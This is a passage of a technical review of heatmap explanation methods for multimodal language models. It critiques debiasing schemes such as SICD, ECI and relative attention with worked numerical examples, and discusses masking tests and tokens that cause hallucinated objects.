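| Diffusion-CAM | 30.10 | 2.58 | 23.04 | 28.41 | 2.02 | 20.53 |

Diffusion-CAM leads on both datasets, and its concentration is also the highest, at 51.4% on COCO Caption and 86.1% on GranDf. But on COCO Caption its raw map scores 20.12%, about the same as Grad-CAM and LLaVA-CAM, so almost all of its lead there comes from the clean-up. Adding Adaptive Kernel Denoising alone puts the raw map nearly 6 points ahead of the best baseline, so much of the advantage might disappear if the older methods used the same filter.

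The paper's subtitle promises "Faithful Visual Explanations", but all four scores measure plausibility.

### Do extra function words blur the map?

Zuo and colleagues also tested the linguistic economy hypothesis directly on 200 COCO images. For each image, they prepared four captions from the same description. These included a concise version with only content words, a verbose version with additional function words, and a repeated version with duplicated function words.

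The researchers used teacher forcing, which means they supplied the words of the caption and the model only scored them. This keeps the comparison controlled, because a model that wrote its own captions might mention different objects each time. With a diffusion model, the scores also depend on which positions remain masked during scoring, and the description of the test omits this detail.

| Caption | Obj-IoU | Contrast | Concentration (%) | F3 |
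|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.234 | 2.35 | 43.6 | 0.194 |
| Original | 0.209 | 2.19 | 41.3 | 0.185 |
| Verbose | 0.197 | 2.13 | 39.2 | 0.183 |
| Repeated | 0.191 | 2.10 | 39.0 | 0.181 |

All four measures fall from each row to the next, as the hypothesis predicts. Zuo and colleagues conclude that redundant function words cause interference.

The way they build the raw map suggests a simpler explanation. If the summed score includes every word of the caption, adding function words adds their maps to the total. Li and colleagues found that raw maps for words like "with" can be very bright, so the total could become more diffuse even if the map for "cup" stayed the same. The added words would then change what the heatmap explains without interfering with the explanation of any other word.

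On this reading, leaving function words out of the sum would be easier than estimating the interference and subtracting it. Zuo and colleagues already use software that labels each word's part of speech, so they could identify function words before computing the gradient. The concise captions come close to this, and they score 2.6 points higher than the originals without any subtraction. Shortening the caption isn't quite the same, though, because it may also change how the model scores the remaining words.

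The results also give little support for singling out repeated words. Well over half of the total drop in Obj-IoU occurs between the concise and original captions, when ordinary function words first appear. The verbose and repeated captions differ by only 0.006, less than half the margin of about 0.015 reported for each score. A function word seems to blur the map whether or not it has occurred before, so a rule based on repetition would miss function words that occur only once.

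The experiment tests the reasoning behind SICD but not SICD itself. A stricter version would compute the gradient for "cup" alone and vary the words around it to show whether those words interfere with its map. Applying SICD to the repeated captions would then show whether it can restore the map that the concise captions produce.

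## When repetition and outlier rules remove the wrong thing

Single-Instance Causal Debiasing (SICD) uses repeated words and unusually bright patches to identify confounders, but real visual evidence can produce both. The worked examples in this section apply the published formulas to small invented maps. They are not results from Zuo and colleagues, and it is unknown how often such cases occur in real heatmaps.

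### Small objects are outliers too

Suppose a map has only two levels of brightness. A share p of the patches shows the object and has brightness h, and the rest has a lower brightness l. With d = h − l, the mean and standard deviation are

μ = l + p · d and σ = d · √( p(1 − p) )

The object's patches exceed the bound μ + kσ when

(1 − p) · d > k · d · √( p(1 − p) )

Dividing by d, squaring both sides and simplifying gives

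p < 1 / (1 + k²)

SICD uses k = 2, so any object that covers less than 20% of such a map counts as an outlier. In a square image, a square object would need sides at least 45% as long as the image's to avoid being counted as one.

The contrast d cancels out, so it makes no difference how brightly the object stands out. Four patches at 0.2 on a background of 0.1 are outliers just as four patches at 1.0 are. The table shows maps of 100 patches with the object at 1.0 and the background at 0.1:

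| Object's share of the map | Mean | Standard deviation | Outlier bound | Skewness | Object flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.136 | 0.176 | 0.489 | 4.7 | Yes |
| 10% | 0.190 | 0.270 | 0.730 | 2.7 | Yes |
| 19% | 0.271 | 0.353 | 0.977 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 25% | 0.325 | 0.390 | 1.104 | 1.2 | No |

If the answer has no repeated words, M_out keeps flagged patches at their own brightness, and the cap doesn't take effect, then SICD subtracts 1.0 from each of the 4% object's four patches. The background stays at 0.1, so the object becomes the darkest part of the heatmap.

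The mean and standard deviation don't depend on where the patches are. If the heatmap values are the same, four adjacent patches on a fork and four patches scattered across the sky give the same bound and are dimmed by the same amount.

Real maps have more than two levels, and variation in the background raises the bound. But in the 4% example, the background's standard deviation would have to reach about 0.4, four times its mean, for the rule to keep the small object. The rule can also miss a confounder that covers more than a fifth of the map, such as a bright band along the bottom, because it is too large to be an outlier.

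### Why the gate and the fit don't protect the object

SICD runs only on maps with high variance or skewness, which Zuo and colleagues expect to leave descriptions without repetition intact. But the gate examines the map and not the text, and a small object makes a map highly skewed. For two levels of brightness,

skewness = (1 − 2p) / √( p(1 − p) )

The skewness is 1.5 at p = 20% and rises as the object gets smaller. A gate with a skewness threshold of 1.5 or less would therefore open for every object that the outlier rule flags. Raising the threshold to 3 would spare objects that cover more than about 8% of the map, but the gate would still open for smaller ones.

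A gate based on variance would be less likely to remove small objects, because they add less variance. Zuo and colleagues give no thresholds for SICD's gate, but in another module they count a standard deviation above 0.22 as high. By that standard, the 4% object would escape removal but the 10% object would not.

The least-squares fit doesn't prevent this either. In the 4% example, the sum of squares Σ (M − λ · I)² starts at 4.96, and the object contributes 4.00 of that. Erasing the object lowers the sum to 0.96, the lowest value any λ can give. The formula has no term for words, objects or neighbouring patches that could penalize this solution.

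M_out is also guaranteed to fit the flagged patches perfectly, because it is a copy of part of M. Estimated Causal Inference (ECI) builds its interference map from other words, so an object can stay in the heatmap if those words don't highlight it.

SICD limits the damage with a cap: with ω_out = 0.5 and λ_max = 1, it removes at most half of a flagged patch's brightness. This leaves the object at 0.5, still five times as bright as the background. Lowering ω_out to 0.25 leaves the object at 0.75. However, specks as bright as the object are dimmed by the same amount, so a setting that preserves small objects also preserves the specks that the rule is meant to remove.

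### Words that repeat for good reasons

Zuo and colleagues base the repetition rule on the observation that people usually group objects, as in "two sheep", so the words that recur are mostly function words such as "a" and "the". But grouping is less natural when the objects need separate descriptions, as in "a red cup and a blue cup", which repeats "cup" as often as "a".

It is unclear whether SICD would treat "cup" as a confounder, because Zuo and colleagues define M_rep as the activations of repeated function words, while the caption of their diagram mentions only repeated tokens. An example with four patches shows why the difference matters.

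Suppose the maps for "a" and "and" have a brightness of 0.2 everywhere. The map for "cup" has 0.8 on each cup and 0.1 on the table, and "red" and "blue" each add 0.5 to the right cup. The raw map is the sum over all seven words:

| | Red cup | Blue cup | Table | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw map | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| After subtracting the maps of "a" and "cup" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| After subtracting the map of "a" only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
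| Sum of the maps of "red", "blue" and "cup", with no subtraction | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

Both subtractions use the least-squares strength with no upper limit. If "cup" counts as a repeated word, both cups disappear from the heatmap and only a trace of the wall remains.

If only "a" counts, the cups remain in the heatmap, but the amount subtracted has little to do with function words. They contributed 0.6 to each patch, but SICD subtracts 1.7, the mean of the raw map. This happens whenever M_rep is perfectly flat, because the best-fitting flat map is always the mean, however bright or dim the function words were.

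Content words also recur in longer descriptions that have no lists. For example, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues show a normal description of a rural landscape, generated by the diffusion model LLaDA-V, that contains "barn" three times and "rural" twice. One-sentence captions are less likely to repeat content words because they are shorter.

ECI, the method by Li and colleagues, never subtracts the map of an earlier token identical to the one being explained, whereas in SICD repetition is a reason to subtract.

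Even a rule limited to function words depends on which words it treats as function words. Li and colleagues, for example, exclude prepositions and numerals. The description "two cats on the sofa and two dogs on the rug" repeats both "two" and "on". Subtracting the maps for those words could remove evidence of how many animals there are and where they are.

A one-word answer has the opposite problem, because nothing repeats. If the question is what is next to the plate and the model answers "fork", M_rep is empty and only the outlier rule applies. Any spill-over onto the plate remains unless it is bright enough to be an outlier, and the fork may be small enough that the rule removes it.

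The rule's effect also depends on the language. Polish has no articles, so "a red cup and a blue cup" becomes "czerwony kubek i niebieski kubek", which repeats only "kubek" (cup). A rule that counts all repeated words would target only the object, and one limited to function words would find nothing to subtract.

Counting tokens instead of words can cause further errors. If a model splits "snowboard" and "surfboard" into two pieces each, the piece "board" may repeat even though each word appears only once. Conversely, "cup" and "cups" may be different tokens, so they would be counted separately even though they name the same kind of object.

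### When the model gets stuck on a word

Diffusion models can also repeat words because of a decoding fault, as in a caption that contains "The the sky is is a soft blue, dotted with a few clouds". Zhao, Zhang and colleagues call this fault the "Repeat Curse" and trace it to caching, the reuse of stored results between steps.

Reusing the states of answer tokens caused repetition in the tests because these states change as the model fills in the answer, while reusing the states of image and prompt tokens caused none. The caching method tested normally also recomputes the answer tokens that change most between steps. With that feature off and the image and prompt tokens refreshed every 25 steps, refreshing the answer tokens only every third step made 79.9% of responses repetitive. Refreshing them every seventh step raised this to 89.7%.

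The table shows the share of responses with at least one immediate repetition:

| Model and setting | Without caching | With caching of answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-V, up to 64 tokens | 3.3% | 65.6% |
| LLaDA-V, up to 512 tokens | 6.9% | 82.3% |
| MMaDA, another diffusion model | 6.0% | 55.0% |

Zuo and colleagues document their procedure for LaViDa, which showed no repetition even when it reused the states of the image and prompt, so the fault probably had little effect on their results. It matters more for their claim that the method applies to diffusion multimodal models in general, because they name LLaDA-V and MMaDA among the models the method could explain.

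The repeated words fit SICD's assumption fairly well. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues examined 200 repetitive responses and found that most of the repeated words were function words. The most common were "the", with a repetition ratio of 98%, "of" with 76% and "a" with 56%. SICD would therefore seldom mistake a repeated noun for a confounder in such captions, although Li and colleagues would exclude "of" because it is a preposition.

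Even so, removing the repeated words may not fix what caused them. On the maths benchmark MathVista, caching lowered LLaDA-V's score from 59.7 to 54.9. A penalty on repeated word pairs cut immediate repetition from 6.9% to 2.4%, but the score also fell, to 54.0. A method that strengthens attention between neighbouring tokens and avoids uncertain ones brought the score back to 59.7. This suggests that the repetition is one effect of a wider disturbance. If that disturbance also affects the heatmap, subtracting the map of "the" would not remove most of the damage.

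### What information density has to do with it

Zuo and colleagues also cite research on uniform information density, the hypothesis that speakers try to spread information evenly through a sentence. Researchers usually measure the information in a word by its surprisal:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P( w | preceding words )

Surprisal is zero for a word that was certain to come next and one bit for a word with a probability of one half. Zuo and colleagues give the example of the optional "that" in English. According to the hypothesis, speakers should be more likely to include it when the next part of the sentence would otherwise pack in too much information.

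This claim is about when speakers include an optional word, so it doesn't predict which words will recur in a caption. Most articles aren't optional anyway. "The" recurs because English grammar requires it or a similar word before many nouns, even when the speaker wants to be brief.

If speakers do omit function words that serve no purpose, those that remain should be less redundant than average, which is the opposite of what SICD assumes. Content words can have low surprisal too. After "a red cup and a blue", a model might give "cup" a probability of 90%, which is a surprisal of only 0.15 bits. By this measure "cup" is almost completely redundant, but it is the word for which a reader would most want to see the evidence.

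The hypothesis also concerns sentences and makes no prediction about heatmaps. In an appendix, Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that they mean linguistic economy as an empirical hypothesis about model explanations, not a universal claim about language, so its support has to come from their caption test. That test shows that extra function words accompany more diffuse maps, but it gives little reason to single out repeated function words.

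### What the average gains can hide

The best argument for SICD is that it helps on average with almost no slowdown. It improved every reported score on COCO Caption, and all four clean-up modules together add only 0.7% to the running time. SICD needs no reference set, and the bright patches it targets in skies and corners do occur in raw maps.

Concentration, the share of brightness that falls on labelled objects, rose from 41.4% to 44.3%, which can happen only if SICD removed proportionally more from the background than from the objects. If we treat the averages as a single map, we can roughly estimate how much of the removed brightness came from objects. It would be about 15% if SICD removed a tenth of the total brightness, and about 30% if it removed a fifth. In both cases, most of the removed brightness would come from the background, but the amount removed from objects would not be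 negligible.

The improvement in Obj-IoU is weaker evidence, because this score can rise when SICD removes the right object's brightest part. Suppose an object covers 16 of 100 patches, with four central patches at 1.0 and twelve at the edge at 0.4, on a background of 0.1. The outlier bound is 0.56, so SICD erases the centre and leaves a ring:

| | Obj-IoU | Contrast | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
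| Before | 25% | 5.5 | 51% |
| After | 75% | 3.0 | 36% |

Before the correction, Otsu thresholding marks only the four central patches as bright. Afterwards, it marks the twelve patches of the ring, which cover more of the object's outline. Obj-IoU triples even though the correction removed the strongest evidence. But contrast and concentration fall. Both rose in the ablation, so this can't be what usually happens.

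Losses on small objects could also go unnoticed in the averages. Only the best overlap in each image counts, so erasing a remote control from the map does not lower the score if the map still covers the sofa. Reporting the scores by object size, and separately for the maps on which the gate opened, would show whether SICD harms small objects.

### Explaining only the content words

The caption test already suggested a simpler remedy, which is to leave function words out of the sum that Diffusion-CAM explains:

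target score = Σ over content words t of z(t)

where z(t) is the model's score for token t.

In the cup example, the content words alone give 2.1 on each cup, 0.2 on the table and 0 on the wall. Repeated words, such as a second "cup" or a stuttered "the", no longer cause special difficulty. If a word has several tokens, they can stay together. The method would also work in Polish, given software that identifies Polish parts of speech.

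Choosing which words to filter still requires care. The function-word list that Li and colleagues use would keep "two" and "on" in the explanation, but it includes interjections, which normally include "yes". If a model answers "yes" to "Is there a dog?", filtering by that list would leave no words to explain. Keeping every word of a very short answer would be a sensible exception. Pronouns such as "her" may also need an exception, since they can depend on the image.

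Zuo and colleagues haven't tested this alternative directly. A direct test would keep the full caption, compute the gradient for its content words only, and compare the result with SICD on the same images.

Choosing the words would not remove position bias, spill-over between content words or bright specks. A filter that checks neighbouring patches would remove specks more safely than a global brightness bound, provided its window is small compared with the object. Kang and colleagues' test for attention sinks does not depend on the object's size, because it examines a token's internal vector instead of its brightness in the map. But even a correctly identified sink may have influenced the answer, and removing it would then make the heatmap cleaner but less faithful.

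## Comparing two readings of the same image

A rule that uses only one heatmap can't distinguish a stray bright speck from a small fork. Researchers can get more information without collecting other images by running the model on the same image again under different conditions. If a patch of blank wall is equally bright whether the question is about the fork or the curtains, its brightness probably isn't evidence for either. Unlike an average over many photographs, this comparison can reveal a sink activation that appears in only one photograph.

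### Reading the image at several sizes

In *Explaining Multimodal LLMs via Intra-Modal Token Interactions*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025) first published the method they now call Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization. It builds on Token Activation Map and changes both the raw map and how Estimated Causal Inference (ECI) weights the heatmaps of earlier words.

Evidence Recomposition has the model process the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its original size. At each size, it computes the usual classifier projection for the word, stretches the map back to the original size, and takes the average:

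A(p) = ( A₅₀(p) + A₇₅(p) + A₁₀₀(p) ) / 3

When the image is shrunk to half its width and height, one patch covers four times as much of the scene, so a patch that showed only a dog's ear may now show most of its head. LLaVA-1.5 accepts only one input size, so for that model the smaller image is pasted onto a blank background.

This step treats what stays constant across the three sizes as signal rather than bias. A patch that scores 0.9 at one size and 0 at the other two averages 0.3, while a patch that scores 0.6 at every size stays at 0.6. The average therefore dims specks that depend on where the grid lines fall, but it does not dim a sink that is bright at all three sizes.

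### Weighting earlier words by what the model predicted

Predictive Context Residualization then subtracts a mix of the earlier tokens' maps. For every text position, it lists the 50 words that the model ranked highest there. It compares the list for an earlier token j with the list for the target, using a measure called rank-biased overlap:

r(j) = (1 − θ) · Σ over depths d of θ^(d−1) · (words shared by the two top-d lists) / d

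The constant θ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the top of the list counts. The overlap is 0 for lists with nothing in common and approaches 1 for long identical lists. The context map is

E = Σ (1 − r(j)) · A(j) / Σ (1 − r(j))

where each A(j) is already an average over image sizes. The remaining steps are the same as in Token Activation Map.

Liang and colleagues compare ranks because a relation between words can be hard to see in raw scores. For example, when a model generates "traffic", its score for "light" may be low even though "light" is among its top candidates.

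Giving related words the least weight protects shared evidence only partly. Suppose a caption has already named a dog, and "animal" has 30 context tokens, with an overlap of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.05 for each of the others. The map for "dog" then gets 0.7% of the weight, compared with 3.3% in a plain average. Each of the others gets 3.4%, so the context map is still close to a plain average of everything except "dog". If many of those maps are also bright on the dog, subtracting the context map still removes evidence for "animal".

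### Results against Token Activation Map

The first version of the paper reports these scores for Qwen2-VL-2B:

| Dataset | Method | Obj-IoU (%) | Func-IoU (%) | F1-IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO Caption | Token Activation Map | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 |
| COCO Caption | Liang and colleagues | 29.35 | 91.57 | 44.45 |
| GranDf | Token Activation Map | 18.65 | 88.97 | 30.83 |
| GranDf | Liang and colleagues | 23.32 | 91.85 | 37.20 |
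| OpenPSG | Token Activation Map | 26.26 | 92.99 | 40.95 |
| OpenPSG | Liang and colleagues | 29.20 | 94.69 | 44.64 |

On COCO Caption, most of the improvement comes from function words. On the other two datasets, Token Activation Map already keeps the maps for function words dark, and the gain comes mainly from objects. All three scores also rose on every dataset for each of the six other models tested. InternVL2.5-8B gained the most, with its Obj-IoU on COCO Caption rising from 19.98% to 32.16%.

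Their ablation on COCO Caption separates the two steps. Every row includes the rank Gaussian filter:

| Image sizes | Subtraction | Qwen2-VL-2B Obj-IoU (%) | Qwen2-VL-2B Func-IoU (%) | Qwen2-VL-2B F1-IoU (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B F1-IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | 24.82 | 43.34 | 31.57 | 31.00 |
| One | Unweighted mean | 27.84 | 49.85 | 35.72 | 38.13 |
| One | ECI | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 | 39.17 |
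| One | Rank-based | 27.07 | 91.43 | 41.78 | 42.19 |
| Three, averaged | None | 25.81 | 63.21 | 36.65 | 35.27 |
| Three, averaged | Rank-based | 29.35 | 91.57 | 44.45 | 45.34 |

Qwen's object maps score slightly better with the unweighted mean than with the rank-based weights. The gain on objects comes from the extra image sizes, which add 2.3 points when combined with the rank-based subtraction. It's unclear whether the extra sizes would help ECI as much, since the ablation doesn't combine the two.

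The function-word score is harder to explain. Rank-based weights raise it by almost 42 points over the unweighted mean, which is surprising if the weights are nearly uniform, as in the example above. The increase may instead come from a base map that Liang and colleagues add to the context, taken from the vocabulary entry that matches the image least. This gives a context map to the first prompt token, which previously had nothing before it to subtract. Li and colleagues relied on that token's unprocessed map to penalise methods that dim everything, so the base map could weaken this safeguard in their metric. Testing the base map separately would show whether it explains the increase.

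It is also doubtful that agreement between sizes explains the effect of averaging. Taking the maximum over the three sizes would preserve the brightness of a speck that appeared at only one size. Yet when Liang and colleagues did this, Func-IoU without subtraction was 63.77%, slightly higher than with the mean.

The LLaVA-1.5-7B results also contain a discrepancy. The comparison across models lists an F1-IoU of 38.13% for Token Activation Map, but the ablation lists that figure for the unweighted mean. If the ablation is right, the method's lead on that model is 6.2 points rather than 7.2.

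The current version keeps both steps but explains them differently. The first version argued that a single patch carries too little context. The current one accepts that a patch's vector already includes information from elsewhere in the image, and attributes the problem to the projection, which assigns the whole score to one grid cell. It also adds tests that delete or restore bright regions while keeping the preceding text fixed, and acknowledges that the context map may contain useful evidence when an earlier word and the target refer to the same part of the image.

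### Dividing by a generic request

Changing the question instead of the image size gives a more direct test of what stays constant. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, record the attention from the position where the answer starts to each image patch, averaged over heads. They do this once for the real question q and once for the request g, "Write a general description of the image." The relative attention is

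A_rel(p) = A(q, p) / A(g, p)

For example, a photograph might have a blank wall that acts as a sink, a fork and a bare table, and the question might ask which utensil is in the picture:

| | Wall (sink) | Fork | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention for the question | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Attention for the generic request | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Relative attention | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In the plain attention map, the wall is five times as bright as the fork. After the division, the fork is three times as bright as the wall. Division still works if the attention on the wall, which is the sink, changes a little. If the question raised that attention to 0.72, the wall's ratio would be only 1.2. Subtraction would leave 0.12 on the wall and 0.08 on the fork, so the wall would still be the brightest patch.

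Zhang and colleagues tested relative attention on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in photographs. They drew boxes around the answers by hand and kept 4,370 questions with a single answer region. They divided the relative attention inside each box by the average for boxes of the same size elsewhere in the image. In all four models they tested, including LLaVA-1.5, this ratio was above 1 in most layers. The ratio was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so a well-placed heatmap is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

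They also used the maps to choose a region of each image and gave the model an enlarged crop of it along with the original. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.2% on TextVQA and from 42.4% to 62.3% on V*, a benchmark of small details in large photographs. On GQA, where the relevant objects are larger, it rose by only half a point. They don't report the same test with plain attention or measure overlap with object outlines, so these results don't show how much the division contributed.

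*Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, compares plain attention with relative attention. The correlation between attention to the correct option and solving the puzzle was 0.34 for plain attention and 0.41 for relative attention, so the variance explained rose from about 12% to 17%.

### What the division assumes

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing by Contrastive Attention*, state the assumption behind the division explicitly. They treat attention as the product of a visual factor V, which belongs to the image, and a semantic factor S, which depends on the question:

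A(q, p) = V(p) · S(q, p)

Dividing by the generic map cancels V and leaves S(q, p) / S(g, p). This ratio is proportional to the evidence for the question only if S(g, p), the term for the generic request, is the same across the whole image.

As support, they report that the generic map is close to uniform, with a divergence from a uniform map of 0.147, compared with 0.812 for a question. But the generic map is V times S, so this measurement doesn't isolate S. If the product is nearly flat because both factors are nearly flat, there is little visual noise to remove and the division changes little. If strong sinks are present, the map shouldn't be flat.

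The CARVE method adds a constant λ = 0.05 to the denominator to prevent very large ratios where generic attention is close to zero. This constant is large compared with ordinary attention weights, which average below 0.002 across LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens. Unless the maps are rescaled first, λ dominates the denominator for most patches, and the result is close to plain question attention, with only the strongest sinks reduced.

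CARVE masks and crops the image according to the corrected map, then has the model answer the question again. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on 500 TextVQA questions was 75.0% without masking, 78.6% with a mask from plain question attention and 82.0% with a mask from question attention divided by the generic map. Subtracting the generic map instead of dividing by it roughly halved the gain. On two other benchmarks, division improved accuracy over plain question attention by only 0.04 points (one of 2,500 chart questions) and 0.2 points (about four of 2,017 science questions).

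The wording of the generic request also affects accuracy. On 1,000 TextVQA questions with a smaller model, five wordings raised accuracy by 2.4 to 4.8 points, and the one Zhang and colleagues had used raised it the most.

### Comparing an early layer with a late one

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, keep both the image and the question fixed. Their "contrastive attention" compares two layers from the same pass through the model:

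C(p) = A₂₈(p) − A_i(p)

The earlier layer i is the one whose attention differs most from that of layer 28, measured by the Hellinger distance:

H = √( ½ · Σ ( √A_i(p) − √A₂₈(p) )² )

They call layer 28 the final layer, although their own plots for LLaVA-1.5 cover 32 layers.

The idea comes from 1,000 TextVQA examples, each marked with the answer region and a distracting region that received high attention. Attention to the answer rose in deeper layers, while attention to the distracting region stayed high in all of them. Subtracting an early layer's map from a later one should therefore cancel the distraction.

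However, that works only if the early layer already has the distraction, and the selection rule favours layers that don't. Suppose there are two candidates for the early layer:

| | Sink | Fork | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 28 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Candidate with the sink | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Candidate without the sink | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The Hellinger distance from layer 28 is 0.23 for the candidate with the sink and 0.55 for the candidate without it, so the rule picks the one without the sink. Subtracting that candidate leaves 0.5 on the sink and 0.2 on the fork. Subtracting the other would have left nothing on the sink and the same 0.2 on the fork.

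This could happen in practice. When Song and colleagues let the rule select any layer, it selected layer 2 most often, including for more than 86% of the examples from one document benchmark. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, sinks begin to attract attention only around that layer. The best results came from limiting the selection to layers where blanking out the visual tokens greatly reduced accuracy.

The late layer may not be the best one to read either. *From Attenuation to Attention* (2026) found in 500 examples that visual attention focused on the relevant region around layers 15 and 16, then became more uniform in deeper layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, however, Ge and colleagues found that attention became more concentrated with depth.

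Song and colleagues cut out the regions that their map highlights and give them to the model together with the original image. The table shows average accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks:

| Model | Unmodified (%) | Cropping method of Zhang and colleagues (%) | Contrastive attention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 56.34 | 57.60 | 59.16 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 66.22 | 67.40 | 68.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 75.15 | 77.29 | 77.66 |

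Question-answering accuracy improves consistently, but this doesn't establish that the heatmaps are accurate. The model still sees the whole image, so a badly placed crop may do little harm.

### When the generic request finds the answer too

A request to describe a photograph of a dog will direct attention to the dog. Suppose the dog gets 0.30 of the attention for this generic request and 0.36 for "What animal is this?", while a patch of grass goes from 0.01 to 0.02. The relative attention, which is the second value divided by the first, is 1.2 for the dog and 2 for the grass, so the grass looks brighter than the dog in the heatmap. This happens because the generic request's attention map, like a dataset average, contains evidence for the answer.

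This problem is unlikely to show up on TextVQA. In 73% of the questions that Zhang and colleagues examined, the answer region covered less than 5% of the image, and a general description could easily omit a detail that small.

Captions are the worst case for this comparison. If the prompt being explained is itself "Write a general description of the image", the two readings are identical, so the relative attention at the start of the answer is exactly 1 everywhere. Explaining "fork" later in the caption would require another reference, such as attention from the other answer words, and one would then have to decide which words to subtract, as in ECI.

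A bias that depends on the question also survives the division. *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold* (2026) mentions work on unusual attention patterns that misleading prompts trigger. If someone asks about the cat on an empty sofa, the question may draw the model's attention to a cushion. The generic request doesn't mention a cat, so the cushion stays bright after the division.

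A single extra reading can't average out random variation either. If the attention values in both readings vary independently by 10%, their ratio varies by about 14%. Averaging the denominator over 1,000 reference images makes its contribution to that variation negligible.

The extra readings also take time for every new image, while a reference set needs processing only once per model. Relative attention added 1.16 seconds for LLaVA-1.5 on a graphics processor, about as long as generating seven answer tokens. CARVE needs three passes and increased the time per chart question for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 0.42 to 1.29 seconds. Developers who ask several questions about one image can reduce the added time by reusing the generic map. Contrastive attention gets both of its maps from one pass and needs a second only to answer the question again with the cropped image.

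## Testing whether the removed activations affected the answer

A correction can make a heatmap look cleaner by removing brightness that had nothing to do with the model's answer, or brightness that the viewer simply did not want to see. To tell which it removed, researchers have to change the image or the model's internal vectors and see whether the answer changes.

### Why object outlines can't settle the question

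Suppose two models caption the same photograph "a plate with a fork", and their raw heatmaps for "fork" are identical, bright on both the fork and the plate. The table shows the probability that each model gives to "fork" when some of the patches are missing:

| Patches removed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fork | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Plate | 0.57 | 0.20 |

Model A hardly uses the plate, so a correction that darkens the plate is right. Model B depends on the plate even more than on the fork, so the same correction hides the main reason for its answer. But the correction raises the map's overlap with the outline of the fork (its Obj-IoU) by the same amount for both models, so Obj-IoU can improve even when a correction hides a model's real reliance on the background.

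Obj-IoU also leaves out some of the words that most need explaining. Li and colleagues find a word's mask by matching the word to the names of the labelled objects in the image. If a model reports a fork that isn't there, the word "fork" has no mask and doesn't affect the score.

### Holding the answer fixed

Li and colleagues chose outlines because they consider deletion tests invalid for multimodal models. An image classifier still scores the same class after part of the image is masked, so one can measure how far the score falls. A multimodal model may write a different caption after the masking. "Fork" may disappear or follow different words, so comparing its confidence before and after would make little sense. They also consider the amount of computation unacceptable, because the test needs a new run for every combination of token and masked region.

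Teacher forcing, which Zuo and colleagues used in their caption test, avoids this problem by keeping the original caption fixed. The effect of a set of patches S on a word w is then

effect(S) = ln P( w | image, question, earlier words ) − ln P( w | image without S, question, earlier words )

For model A, the effect is ln(0.60 / 0.12) ≈ 1.61 for the fork and 0.05 for the plate. For model B, it is 0.69 for the fork and 1.10 for the plate.

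Supplying the caption also reduces the computation needed. In a model that generates text from left to right, one pass over a supplied caption gives the probability of every word. Removing each of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens in turn takes 577 passes for the whole caption, including one with the intact image, whereas testing twelve words separately would take almost 7,000.

Checking a correction takes much less computation than building a heatmap from deletions. To check whether Estimated Causal Inference (ECI) removed evidence for "fork", a developer could delete the patches that it darkened most, then delete the same number of patches that it left bright. This takes three passes, including one on the intact image as a baseline.

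Li and colleagues' failure analyses could use such a check. In one example, Qwen2-VL-2B answers "living wall" when asked what type of plant a photograph shows. Their heatmap highlights the wall, and they conclude that the model gave this answer because it focused there. Rescoring the same answer without the wall's patches would test that explanation.

Fixing the text limits the test to what the removed patches add beyond that text. The plate in the image may have led the model to generate "plate", which in turn made "fork" more likely. When the researcher supplies "a plate with a", the word "plate" remains after the plate's patches are removed, so the test excludes this indirect effect. Measuring the total effect requires generating a new caption and checking whether "fork" still appears. Both effects are real, but the effect measured with fixed text is closer to what a heatmap for a single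 word should show.

### Tokens that make a model report absent objects

In *Hallucinatory Image Tokens*, Che, Liu and colleagues let the model rewrite its captions to find out which visual tokens lead it to name objects that aren't in the image.

They first looked for a layer where attention matches the objects. On 500 COCO photographs, they measured what share of an object word's attention to the image fell inside the object's bounding box. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share was above 55% from layer 10 to layer 25 and peaked at layer 15. Attention sinks were also much weaker at layer 15 than at the last layer.

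In one example, the model described a fruit stand with bananas and kiwis as having bananas, apples and oranges. For each piece of the false words, the researchers took the five visual tokens it attended to most, 14 tokens in all, and replaced them with zero vectors. The new caption mentioned kiwis but no apples or oranges. Replacing only three of the 14 had the same effect.

They then compared the internal vectors of these tokens with the model's vocabulary, which is essentially how a projection heatmap works. The three tokens matched "apple" and "orange", so a projection map for "apple" would probably be bright there. The patches show no apple, so this is a confounding activation by the usual definition, but it correctly marks the tokens that caused the word.

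ECI might well remove it. The best matches for these tokens also included "fruit" and "ban", apparently the start of "bananas". The caption had mentioned fruit and bananas before apples, so the maps that ECI subtracts would be bright on the same tokens.

To test the effect more widely, Che and colleagues collected 200 COCO photographs for which human annotators had found false objects in the model's descriptions. Replacing the five most-attended tokens for each false word removed 74% of the false objects and left 68% of the descriptions with none. They also did the same for real objects. Replacing eight tokens removed about 80% of the false objects but only about 10% of the real ones, mostly those that were small or near the edge of the photograph. They estimate that about 1.5% of the image tokens, or roughly nine of 576, are responsible for the false objects.

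Since the model wrote each description anew, some false objects may have disappeared only because the new text happened to differ. Removing the same number of randomly chosen tokens would show how often this happens, but none of the main experiments included this test. Real objects remained in the descriptions, which is a partial control because it shows that the deletions don't disrupt the whole description.

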